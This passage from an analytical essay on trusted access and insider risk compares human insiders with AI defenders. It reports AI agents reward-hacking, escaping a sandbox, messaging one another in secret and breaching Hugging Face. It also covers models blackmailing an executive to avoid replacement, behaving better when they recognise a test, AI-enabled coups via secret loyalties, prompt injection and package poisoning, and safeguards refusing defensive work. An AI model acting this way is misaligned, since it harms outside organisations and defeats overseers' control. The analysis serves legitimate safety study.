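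The main objection to the wider finding is similar. The US may send more trainers to countries whose governments are already fragile. Researchers can adjust for poverty or past coups, but not for warning signs that only American officials knew about. Comparing training with weapons aid would help. If the US sends more of both to unstable countries, but only training is associated with more coups, instability is a less likely explanation.

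Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, point out that most earlier research grouped all types of training together, although a course on military law may affect officers differently from a course on commando raids. They also criticise researchers for concentrating on coups and overlooking quieter ways soldiers influence politics. The 2017 study is good evidence that training doesn't reliably keep an army loyal, but weaker evidence that training causes coups.

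### Afghan allies who shot their trainers

An army can remain an ally while some of its members attack their partners. The NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan armed and trained Afghan soldiers and police, and often lived alongside them. In 2012, the worst year, Afghan personnel carried out more than 40 attacks on coalition troops, killing about 60, roughly 15% of the coalition's deaths that year.

The Afghan forces had about 340,000 members, so the rate was about 12 or 13 attacks per 100,000 person-years. This is lower than the conviction rate of 18 for Texas handgun licence holders, but many Afghan soldiers had no opportunity to attack coalition troops because they never worked near them. Betrayal was rare, but it caused a large share of the deaths because the attackers were armed and standing next to people who trusted them.

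The attacks also damaged the partnership. Commanders restricted joint patrols, paused some training while they rechecked recruits, and assigned armed soldiers to watch over colleagues working with Afghans. There were about a dozen attacks in 2013. The precautions may have helped, but coalition troops were also leaving and had less contact with Afghan units.

General John Allen, who commanded the coalition, estimated in August 2012 that the Taliban were behind about a quarter of the attacks. Many of the others seem to have followed quarrels or personal grievances. Even a perfect check for Taliban links would therefore have missed most of the attackers.

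### Pegasus and its government customers

NSO's best-known product, Pegasus, lets a government secretly read the contents of someone's phone. The company had 60 customers in 40 countries, according to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021). About half were intelligence agencies, and most of the others were police forces.

These customers were vetted defenders in much the same sense as members of a trusted access programme. NSO scored each country on measures such as corruption and the rule of law, then assessed the agency that wanted to buy. In the year to April 2021, it rejected about 15% of potential new Pegasus deals on human rights grounds. It also refused to sell to more than 55 countries.

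NSO has published some figures on what customers did after approval. The 2024 figures come from a TechCrunch story, *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*.

| Period | What NSO disclosed |
|---|---|
| Three years to mid-2021 | Allegations of misuse in less than 0.5% of uses |
| 2021–2023 | 39 reports of misuse, 19 investigations, 6 customers dropped |
| 2024 | 3 investigations, 1 customer dropped, 1 given extra training and monitoring |
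| 2025 | No figures for investigations or dropped customers |

The misuse rate depends heavily on whether it is measured by customer or by use. If NSO still had about 60 customers, it dropped one in ten over three years, or about 3.3% a year. That can be true even if more than 99% of uses drew no complaint. An agency that targets 995 criminals and five journalists has a misuse rate of 0.5% by target, but a count by customer would still include it as an agency that spies on journalists.

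Neither figure measures how much misuse took place. Spyware works only if the target doesn't notice it, so most victims probably never complain. NSO doesn't operate Pegasus for its customers and can't see whom they target unless they share the details.

More than 80 journalists studied a leaked list of over 50,000 phone numbers that NSO customers in at least ten countries had selected for surveillance, according to Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group*. A number's presence on the list doesn't prove that the phone was hacked, but the journalists documented numerous misuses of NSO's technology. Amnesty International's security laboratory found that the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, had been hacked a few days after his death. NSO denied that its technology was used to monitor Khashoggi or the family members the journalists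 asked about.

NSO's denials are hard to assess. The Wire, an Indian news site, contrasts the company's other statements with its claim that it can't see what customers do. When Human Rights Watch (2022) asked about the targeting of one of its own employees, NSO replied that it had seen no evidence that an existing customer was responsible. Human Rights Watch pointed out that this didn't rule out a former customer, and that NSO doesn't publish the names of customers it drops. NSO might also have had incomplete information, because its investigations depend on customers' cooperation.

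NSO Group's contracts require a customer to investigate allegations against itself and report the results. The company can suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate, but it acknowledges "obvious and serious limits" on what it can enforce against a sovereign government. It says confidentiality prevents it from telling victims what happened. In Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*, Danna Ingleton criticised the company's first transparency report for ignoring remedies for victims.

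NSO also has a financial reason to accept a government's explanation, since it estimated that dropping the six customers lost it $57 million in revenue. It published its report on 2025 while trying to enter the US market. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* reports that civil society groups accuse spyware makers of joining diplomatic talks on hacking tools to improve their reputations.

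An AI company that runs its model on its own servers is in a better position than NSO, because it can log every request. But governments may demand the same secrecy from AI companies that they demand from NSO. A company that agreed would, like NSO, have to rely on a suspected government's own account of what it did.

### Cobalt Strike in criminal hands

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool that penetration testers use to imitate an attacker who has already broken into a network. It can control infected computers, steal passwords and spread to other machines. Its owner, Fortra, checks buyers before selling them a licence, but criminals have used it for years, including in ransomware attacks on hospitals.

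Most of them used stolen or leaked copies and removed the licence check, so they didn't have to fool Fortra. This is a case of compromised access. The software runs on the customer's own computers, so Fortra can't switch off a copy that no longer checks its licence.

The defenders instead went after the servers that criminals used to run the tool. In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group obtained a US court order to disrupt them. In one week in June 2024, police and companies in several countries reported 690 internet addresses to service providers, who took down 593 of them. Fortra said in 2025 that it had observed an 80% fall in unauthorised copies over two years. This progress came more than a decade after the tool first went on sale.

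An AI model that stays on its developer's servers can't leak in this way unless someone steals it. A government that insisted on running a copy on its own computers would bring back much of the problem.

### When the AI company or government is the danger

Trusted access programmes mostly deal with whether an AI company can trust its users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are more worried about the leaders of AI companies, governments and armies. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

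They argue that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, but a coup that small can succeed only if the rest of the army doesn't stop it. AI systems that replaced the people a ruler depends on could remove this check in three ways.

| Danger | How it might lead to a coup | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
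| Open loyalty to a leader | A president insists that military robots obey him, and they follow illegal orders | Train AI systems to follow the law; divide control of military systems among several people |
| Secret loyalty | An AI company's chief executive has its systems build new models that secretly serve him, and the army buys them | Let independent auditors examine the models and their training data; buy from several developers |
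| Exclusive access | A few officials have hacking abilities that nobody else can match, and take over the army's robots | Share capabilities with several independent bodies; log how people use them |

A leader who doesn't have to recruit human plotters can probably attempt a coup at lower cost. In the example above from McMahon and Slantchev's model, an army of strength 3 stayed loyal if the enemy's strength was at least 2. If the cost of a coup fell from 0.30 to 0.10, the enemy would need a strength of at least 12 to keep that army loyal. The 0.10 figure is invented to illustrate how quickly an outside threat could stop being enough.

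Defenders could still get early access under these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues want powerful cyber capabilities to go first to people who secure critical systems, much as happened in Project Glasswing. But they would exclude AI company executives and others who are well placed to give a model secret loyalties. They also want several people to oversee the work, so that nobody can be the only person who knows about an important flaw and exploit it instead of fixing it.

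Some of the safeguards have experimental support. In one test that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model didn't. An auditor with only an ordinary customer's access may therefore miss a secret loyalty.

#### Replies to the argument

AI wasn't capable of this when the paper appeared in April 2025, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledged. Its hacking abilities have advanced a great deal since then, but the scenarios involving military AI still require armies to hand over much of their fighting to machines.

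It is also unclear how many leaders would attempt a coup. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about this, and coups have been rare in mature democracies. Their argument is mainly about how much harm is possible and how few people could cause it, so nobody can convert it into a rate per person-year.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) questions whether a coup is the right thing to watch for, since democracies now erode more often through elected leaders gradually extending their own powers than through coups. Davidson and colleagues include this route too, but their safeguards are weaker against it, because an AI system that follows the law would offer little protection from a government that changes the law first. Even if the law stayed the same, an AI developer would struggle to write a clear rule for when a machine may refuse an order. Maurer's work suggests that lawyers have trouble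 saying when even a general may do so.

According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, dividing power among several holders works only if no single coalition can block every route by which a legitimate government could regain control. For example, an army might buy AI systems from three seemingly independent companies, but if all three systems run in data centres owned by a single company, that company could shut them all down.

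The most obvious problem is that a powerful leader could remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that a government can't rewrite a contract with an AI company on its own, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The second reply seems stronger than the first, because a government can put heavy pressure on a company that depends on it for contracts and permits. A leader might even present tighter personal control of AI companies as protection against a coup.

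Some people favour putting the most advanced AI development into a single government project. Davidson and colleagues accept that this could reduce reckless competition and make models harder to steal, but would avoid it unless it were necessary to reduce other risks. If the project's leaders turned harmful, there might be no other developer whose AI could detect this or stop them.

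## When the defender is an AI system

A defensive AI system would hold the dangerous capability itself. It might avoid many of the ways that people turn harmful, but thousands of copies of it can fail together, which people rarely do.

### The case for an AI defender

The main argument for using AI in defence is speed. Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, argues that defences built for human attackers can't keep pace with attacks at machine speed. A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, supports this. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents went from access to one part of a server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

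Hugging Face's own AI helped stop the intruders. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. Other AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The incident is good evidence that defenders need AI, but weaker evidence that AI should act alone, because staff were still responding around the clock.

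The company first tried commercial models for that analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work because the attack records looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A defender who applies for trusted access only after an attack begins may get it too late.

There is little evidence that debts, a failing marriage or a grudge against a manager predict betrayal in people, so the fact that an AI system has none of these may be less of an advantage than it seems.

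Two other advantages are more solid. A developer can put an AI system through the same temptation thousands of times, changing one detail each time, whereas a job applicant would remember the first test. A developer can also record every command the system issues. Those records help only if the system can't alter them and someone reads them in time.

Microsoft already sells products of this kind. Its Project Perception uses separate AI agents to simulate attacks, detect them and repair weaknesses. In October 2026, it added Guardian Agents, which watch an organisation's other AI agents and can recommend or apply limits on what those agents do. According to *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026), people keep control of objectives and consequential decisions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommends treating AI models as insider risks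 because "any sufficiently capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes".

Microsoft also limits Perception's agents to the access they need and has them ask for approval before critical steps. This is sensible, but it gives up some speed, because an agent that needs a manager's approval at three on a Sunday morning has to wait for the manager to respond.

#### A guardrail that doesn't act

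*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own. It would develop theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another AI system's next action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough.

A system without goals would have no reason to betray anyone, but it couldn't write a patch or expel an intruder either. Some other system or person would still have to be able to do those things.

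The guardrail's mistakes would matter too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defensive AI system takes a million actions a day and one of them is harmful. A guardrail that wrongly blocks one in 1,000 harmless actions would block about 1,000 harmless actions a day and catch at most one harmful one. Polygraph screening has the same problem, though reviewing a blocked action takes much less work than investigating an employee. Bengio's paper sets out a research plan, so it gives no error rates from a working guardrail.

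### A thousand guards, or a thousand copies of one guard

People who pass the same vetting still differ from one another, but copies of an AI model share the same flaws. An input that makes one copy fail will therefore often make the others fail too.

Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The table compares 1,000 guards who fail independently with 1,000 copies that always fail together.

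| | 1,000 independent guards | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that none fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all fail | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that two particular guards both fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Both groups have the same rate of harm per guard per year. The independent guards cause a small, steady number of incidents, which an organisation can plan for. The copies will probably cause none for decades and then all fail at once, leaving no working guard to contain the damage. A rule requiring two guards to approve each dangerous action makes the independent guards 100 times safer but doesn't make the copies any safer.

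Real copies fall between these extremes because they work on different tasks and read different things. If *n* guards each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two failures is *r*, the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of the number of failures is:

√[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)]

With 1,000 guards that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 when *r*, the correlation between any two guards' failures, is zero. It rises to about 32 when *r* is 0.1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes years with very many failures much more likely.

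Correlation also makes a good record less informative. If 1,000 independent guards go a year without a failure, the true annual failure rate is probably below 0.3%. With a correlation of 0.1 between their failures, the same 1,000 guards provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and with perfect correlation they provide only as much as one.

Using models from several developers would make it less likely that all the defenders fail in the same way, provided the models don't share the same weaknesses. Using many copies of one model also has an advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw can correct it in every copy, whereas retraining one careless employee doesn't make the others more careful.

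### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. OpenAI had not deployed them as defenders, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

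The sandbox's weak point was Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages and had its own connection to the internet. In May, agents in training began using it to leave one another notes, and some reached the internet through it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Artifactory failed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7.

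By July 8, agents had restored their message board and regained internet access. Two days later, one of them found 14 sets of login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

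Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

#### What caused it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames four patterns in the models' behaviour.

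The first is reward hacking, or earning a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that it had rewarded this in training. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

The agents' persistence made this worse. They rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

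Agents then communicated without authorisation, which let them build on one another's discoveries. OpenAI thinks this communication developed because it had rewarded agents in training for collaborating through an approved tool.

Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission.

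OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the required answer, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

OpenAI's own decisions also contributed. It had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. The company also acknowledges that early warnings should have led to an earlier response.

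#### What it means for defensive AI systems

The incident can't show how often AI defenders betray trust, because the agents weren't defenders, they were working with reduced safeguards, and nobody had given them access to Hugging Face. The harmful events are also difficult to count. The 700 attackers were a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, but they worked together on a single intrusion, which could count as 700 harmful events or as one.

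This incident is better evidence about correlated failure. METR looked at 533 agents that were already active on the message board before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. That percentage may not apply to all copies, since these agents had already chosen to use a forbidden channel. Messages from other agents also influenced them, so shared flaws weren't the only cause. Some agents refused, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't."

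OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. This suggests that the test conditions greatly increased the danger. But a defensive AI system might be more like the tested agents than like ChatGPT, because it would need hacking skills that safeguards don't block, the persistence to work on hard problems for days, and probably a way to communicate with other agents.

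When agents share what they find, a lower rate may also help less than it appears to. One agent found the credentials and later discovered the first way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others followed. Reducing the number of willing agents from 700 to seven might not have prevented the first break-in.

OpenAI still thinks defenders need such models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argues that they could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them at machine speed. Hugging Face's response supports that argument, but the attack shows why a company can't assume a capable agent will stay within its task.

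#### California's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion on November 16. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also alleges that the company's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

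According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state still has to prove these allegations. If the attack was foreseeable, the case is closer to institutional negligence than to an unpredictable machine failure.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic, at least, has disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models compromised outside organisations. Three of them happened after a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, a model published malicious software packages in a public library. Similar failures at a competitor make it less likely that the cause was peculiar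 to OpenAI, though they don't excuse its missed warnings.

### Experiments on models as insider threats

A year before the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic tested whether AI models would betray an employer. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where each model could read and send email.

In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The company's new direction also conflicted with the goal the researchers had given the model. They ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often each model threatened to expose the affair.

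| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

These rates show what the models could do under pressure, but they don't measure how often the models would do it at work. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options and put the compromising information where the model would find it. Anthropic knew of no case in which a deployed model had behaved this way. The results show that an AI system can act like an insider with a grievance if someone gives it a goal and then threatens that goal, even though the system has no debts or career.

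Later research found the behaviour easier to reduce than those rates might suggest. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) borrowed an idea from the management of human insiders and gave models a way to report a concern. Any report guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate across ten models fell from 39% to about 1%. Anthropic also reported that its newer models, starting in autumn 2025, almost never resorted to blackmail in these scenarios. The 2025 rates are therefore a poor guide to current models, though the Hugging Face agents showed that newer models could still cause serious harm in situations nobody had planned.

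### Which findings about people carry over

Human rates of harm per person-year shouldn't be applied to AI systems, because those rates reflect human motives and opportunities, and because copies of an AI system don't fail independently. Some of the predictors of human harm are more useful for AI systems than the rates are.

| Finding about people | Does it apply to AI systems? |
|---|---|
| Past misconduct predicts more of it | Probably, and one copy's record is evidence about every copy, but a new version may behave differently |
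| The employer's conduct matters | Probably, since developers decide what to reward, which safeguards to use and how to respond to alerts |
| Personal crises may trigger betrayal | Not literally, though a threat to a model's goal had a similar effect in experiments |
| Colleagues can encourage harm | Yes, in the Hugging Face case, where agents adopted goals from one another |
| Many people turn years after approval | Time alone doesn't change a fixed model, but updates, long tasks and new inputs can change what it does |

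The employer's conduct is probably the most useful of these for someone choosing a defensive AI system. A customer can't examine a model's motives, but can ask how the developer handled earlier incidents and how soon the developer told the victims. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed private files on an Australian government website for health statistics. The agency that runs the site didn't learn of this until September 10.

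### Harm without any change of aims

A defensive AI system can cause harm while still working to protect people. Attackers may not need its password if they can control the text it processes. A web page or an email can contain text that looks like an instruction from the system's operator, and a system that can't tell it from a real instruction may follow it. As with compromised access, an outsider directs the defender's actions, but secure logins wouldn't prevent this.

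Attackers can also poison the software that an AI system uses. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Mario Vuksan, 2026) describes a campaign called PromptMink, which Vuksan's security company, ReversingLabs, linked to a North Korean hacking group. The group published malicious software packages with documentation written to convince AI coding assistants more than human developers. In one case, a coding agent built on Claude Opus added one of these packages to a cryptocurrency trading project.

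Vuksan wants companies to inspect every package before an agent uses it. His company sells such inspections, but his reasoning is sound, because a rule that lets an agent install packages doesn't show whether a particular package is safe. The same weakness could be worse in a defensive AI system, which may have permission to change software on thousands of machines.

Trusted defenders sometimes cause harm without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches for attacks from deep inside the Windows operating system. The update required 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon crashed the whole computer when it tried to read the missing input.

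Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company's automated check had approved the faulty update because of a bug in the check itself.

The Falcon outage illustrates one danger of defensive AI systems, although Falcon wasn't an autonomous AI agent. Customers had given Falcon deep access so that it could protect them, and that access allowed a small mistake to crash the entire computer. Millions of copies failed for the same reason on the same morning. Sending the update to a small group of machines first would have exposed the fault before most customers received it, whereas vetting CrowdStrike's employees for loyalty would have made no difference.

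### Testing as a form of vetting

Testing is the closest equivalent to vetting for an AI system, and in some ways it is better, because no employer could watch a job applicant face 1,000 realistic temptations. If an AI system completes 1,000 independent test runs without causing harm, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3% per run.

A defensive AI system may act far more often than any employee. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a system that handles a million tasks a day could fail on 3,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. An AI company might be able to do that many runs, but the result would apply only to situations similar to the tests.

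It would also apply only if the model behaved the same way outside the tests. In the blackmail experiments, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. The difference doesn't prove that recognising a test caused the better behaviour, since the model may have reached different conclusions for other reasons.

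Anthropic tried a more direct approach with a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good results were therefore partly due to recognising that it was being tested.

A developer could approve a dangerous system that recognised a good test, but it could also reject a safe system because of a badly designed one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and trying to satisfy its scorer led them to behave much worse than they probably would have in an ordinary product.

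More realistic tests would reduce both errors. They would give a defensive AI system the tools, permissions and instructions it will have at work, and would include tasks it can't complete and messages from other agents urging it to break the rules. Testers would also need to repeat the tests after each update, because an update can change the behavior of even a system with a long clean record.

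## Revoking access, and what revocation cannot undo

No check on a person or an AI system catches every holder who will cause harm, so whoever grants access also needs a way to withdraw it. To revoke access, someone has to notice a sign of trouble, judge whether it is serious, cut off the holder's access everywhere, and warn anyone else who might let the same holder in. Cutting off access quickly achieves little if nobody notices the trouble for years. Peter Williams sold his employer's exploits for more than three years before the FBI identified him, and the group that used Claude Mythos without permission had access for about two weeks.

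### When speed helps

A simple model shows how much a faster cut-off is worth:

expected harm per year = *N* × *p* × (*I* + *d* × *T*)

*N* is the number of holders, and *p* is each holder's yearly chance of turning harmful. *I* is the immediate, irreversible harm. *d* is the further harm per day, and *T* is the number of days until someone revokes access. Faster revocation reduces only *T*.

The two examples below use invented figures. Both assume 1,000 holders, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of turning harmful, so there is one betrayal a year on average.

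| | Negotiator who sells clients' secrets | Researcher who leaks a way to break encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate harm | $50,000 | $100 million |
| Further harm per day | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected yearly harm with a cut-off after 200 days | $4.05 million | $104 million |
| Expected yearly harm with a cut-off after 10 days | $250,000 | $100.2 million |
| Reduction | 94% | 4% |

Stopping the negotiator 190 days earlier prevents nearly all of the damage because he does most of it gradually. The researcher does almost all of the damage on the first day, so even an instant cut-off would leave $100 million of expected harm, whereas halving the number of researchers who know the method would reduce expected harm by $52 million.

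In the model, harm builds up evenly and stops when access ends, and losing access never provokes anyone. Real cases can violate all of these assumptions.

### Noticing a sign and judging it

The US government traditionally reinvestigated clearance holders at intervals. If reviews come every five years and warning signs appear at random times, investigators will learn of a sign two and a half years after it appears, on average. Continuous vetting could reduce that delay to days.

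In the RAND study *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) expected continuous vetting to use much the same data as the older reviews but to check it far more often. Investigators could then concentrate on people the system had flagged, which might also cost less in the long run.

They couldn't establish how well continuous vetting worked, because many government programmes were still in their early phases and most results weren't public. It is unclear whether anyone has since published results that would settle the question. Counting alerts would not be enough, because an alert about an unpaid debt may concern someone who would never have betrayed anyone. A useful study would compare the harm done by similar groups with and without continuous vetting.

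Continuous vetting also works only if the trouble leaves a record, which an arrest usually does but a secret sale to a foreign broker doesn't. Luckey and colleagues add that most behaviour-based methods lack baseline data on how often harmless employees behave the same way.

Once someone has noticed a warning sign, a shortage of people to judge it can delay revocation further. In 2021, Washington State expanded its power to decertify police officers, which ends their right to work as police. The state commission then built up a backlog of more than 1,500 cases and decided some of them years after the officer's conviction, according to InvestigateWest's *A 2021 law expanded Washington’s power to decertify police officers*. The commission hadn't investigated several officers arrested for crashing while driving under the influence.

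People can also decide quickly and get it wrong. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert 13 days before one of the company's agents found the credentials that let agents into Hugging Face, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

### The Akhter brothers

One forgotten account can allow a great deal of damage, as a US government contractor found in February 2025. The contractor supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and employed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access government computers without permission and had been sentenced to prison. The contractor hired them in 2023 and 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the contractor dismissed them in an online meeting after discovering Sohaib's conviction.

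According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the contractor disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection at about 4:50 p.m. on February 18, so he could not log in when he tried five minutes later. Muneeb's access still worked, and at 4:56 he locked other users out of a government database and deleted it. Three minutes later, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, or one every 35 seconds on average.

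The department's press release on Sohaib's conviction says the deletions took several hours, but the indictment gives more specific times. Many of the databases held Freedom of Information Act requests, and others held sensitive investigative files.

Disabling both accounts before the meeting would have prevented the deletions. A faster response afterwards would have helped less, because someone would have had to notice the activity and find the account while Muneeb was deleting a database every 35 seconds. The lesson for organisations is to cut access before telling people they have lost it. This matters most when losing access could give the holder a motive for revenge.

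The contractor also had to consider devices. Muneeb still had his company laptop, and that evening he copied about 1,805 files from it to a USB drive. The files belonged to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of discrimination at work. Two days later he tried at least three times to get into a laptop owned by the Department of Homeland Security.

Some of the harm began before the dismissal. On February 1, at Muneeb's request, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had submitted a complaint to the EEOC, and someone then used it to enter that person's email account. According to the indictment, Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the contractor's network. He used them to get into email accounts hundreds of times, and also entered airline, hotel and bank accounts. This continued until December 2025, more than nine months after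 he lost his job. Revoking his access to the network could not take back the passwords he had copied, although their owners could have made them useless by changing them.

Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on April 15, 2026. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out partway through the hearing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). On May 7 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026, but doesn't specify which brother it is for.

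### Dismissed police officers who find another job

Even if one organisation revokes all of a holder's access, the holder can still ask another for the same power. Police forces provide the best evidence of how often this succeeds.

In *The Wandering Officer*, Grunwald and Rappaport followed 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over about thirty years. In an average year, nearly 1,100 officers, about 3% of the state's total, were working for a Florida agency after another had fired them. Just under 800 of them had been fired for misconduct, and the rest for reasons such as failing to complete their training.

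Dismissal made it harder for officers to return to policing. Only 17% of officers who had just been fired found another full-time police job in Florida, compared with 39% of officers who left a job and had never been fired. The fired officers who did return took almost two years on average and tended to join smaller agencies with less money.

Agencies that hired previously fired officers then fired 18.4% of them, compared with 8.7% of experienced recruits who had never been fired and 10.5% of recruits with no police experience. The gap remained when Grunwald and Rappaport compared the rehired officers with others who had joined nearby agencies at about the same time.

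The researchers considered several explanations for the second dismissals and thought worse behaviour the most plausible, but managers could also be watching recruits with a bad record more closely. More than four in five of the rehired officers had not been fired again by the end of the study. A previous dismissal is therefore a good reason for caution, but barring everyone who has one would mostly exclude people whose next employer was willing to keep them.

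Another study found that officers with any previous police experience were nearly twice as likely as new recruits to be sued for misconduct, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study*. This result isn't directly comparable with the Florida figures, in which experienced officers with a clean record did slightly better than new recruits. The lawsuit study covered all experienced recruits, including any whom a previous agency had dismissed, and it measured lawsuits rather than firings.

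#### Why warnings don't arrive

Some employers never hear about an officer's earlier dismissal. The United States has a national index of decertified officers, but states don't have to contribute to it. Georgia decertified 562 officers in 2015 and reported none of them. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, only 25 states required local police departments to tell the state when an officer left, though that figure comes from a 2012 study and may be out of date.

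Databases that track decertified officers or police misconduct can go out of date or be shut down. New York's database of decertified officers went months without an update, as Central Current's *Inside New York's struggle to ban bad police officers from law enforcement* reports. The federal government launched a misconduct database for its own officers in late 2023 and shut it down in 2025, according to Kolumn Magazine.

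Better lists would help but wouldn't be enough. Florida requires agencies to check an applicant's employment history, so many of the agencies that hired dismissed officers probably knew about the dismissals. A small department may have no better applicant, or may not bear the full cost if the officer harms someone.

AI companies may face a similar temptation, because they compete for customers. A banned user could also move much faster than a dismissed officer, by applying to a competitor's programme the same afternoon or downloading an open-weight model without asking anyone. A warning between companies would need to arrive within hours to make much difference.

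### How AI companies withdraw access

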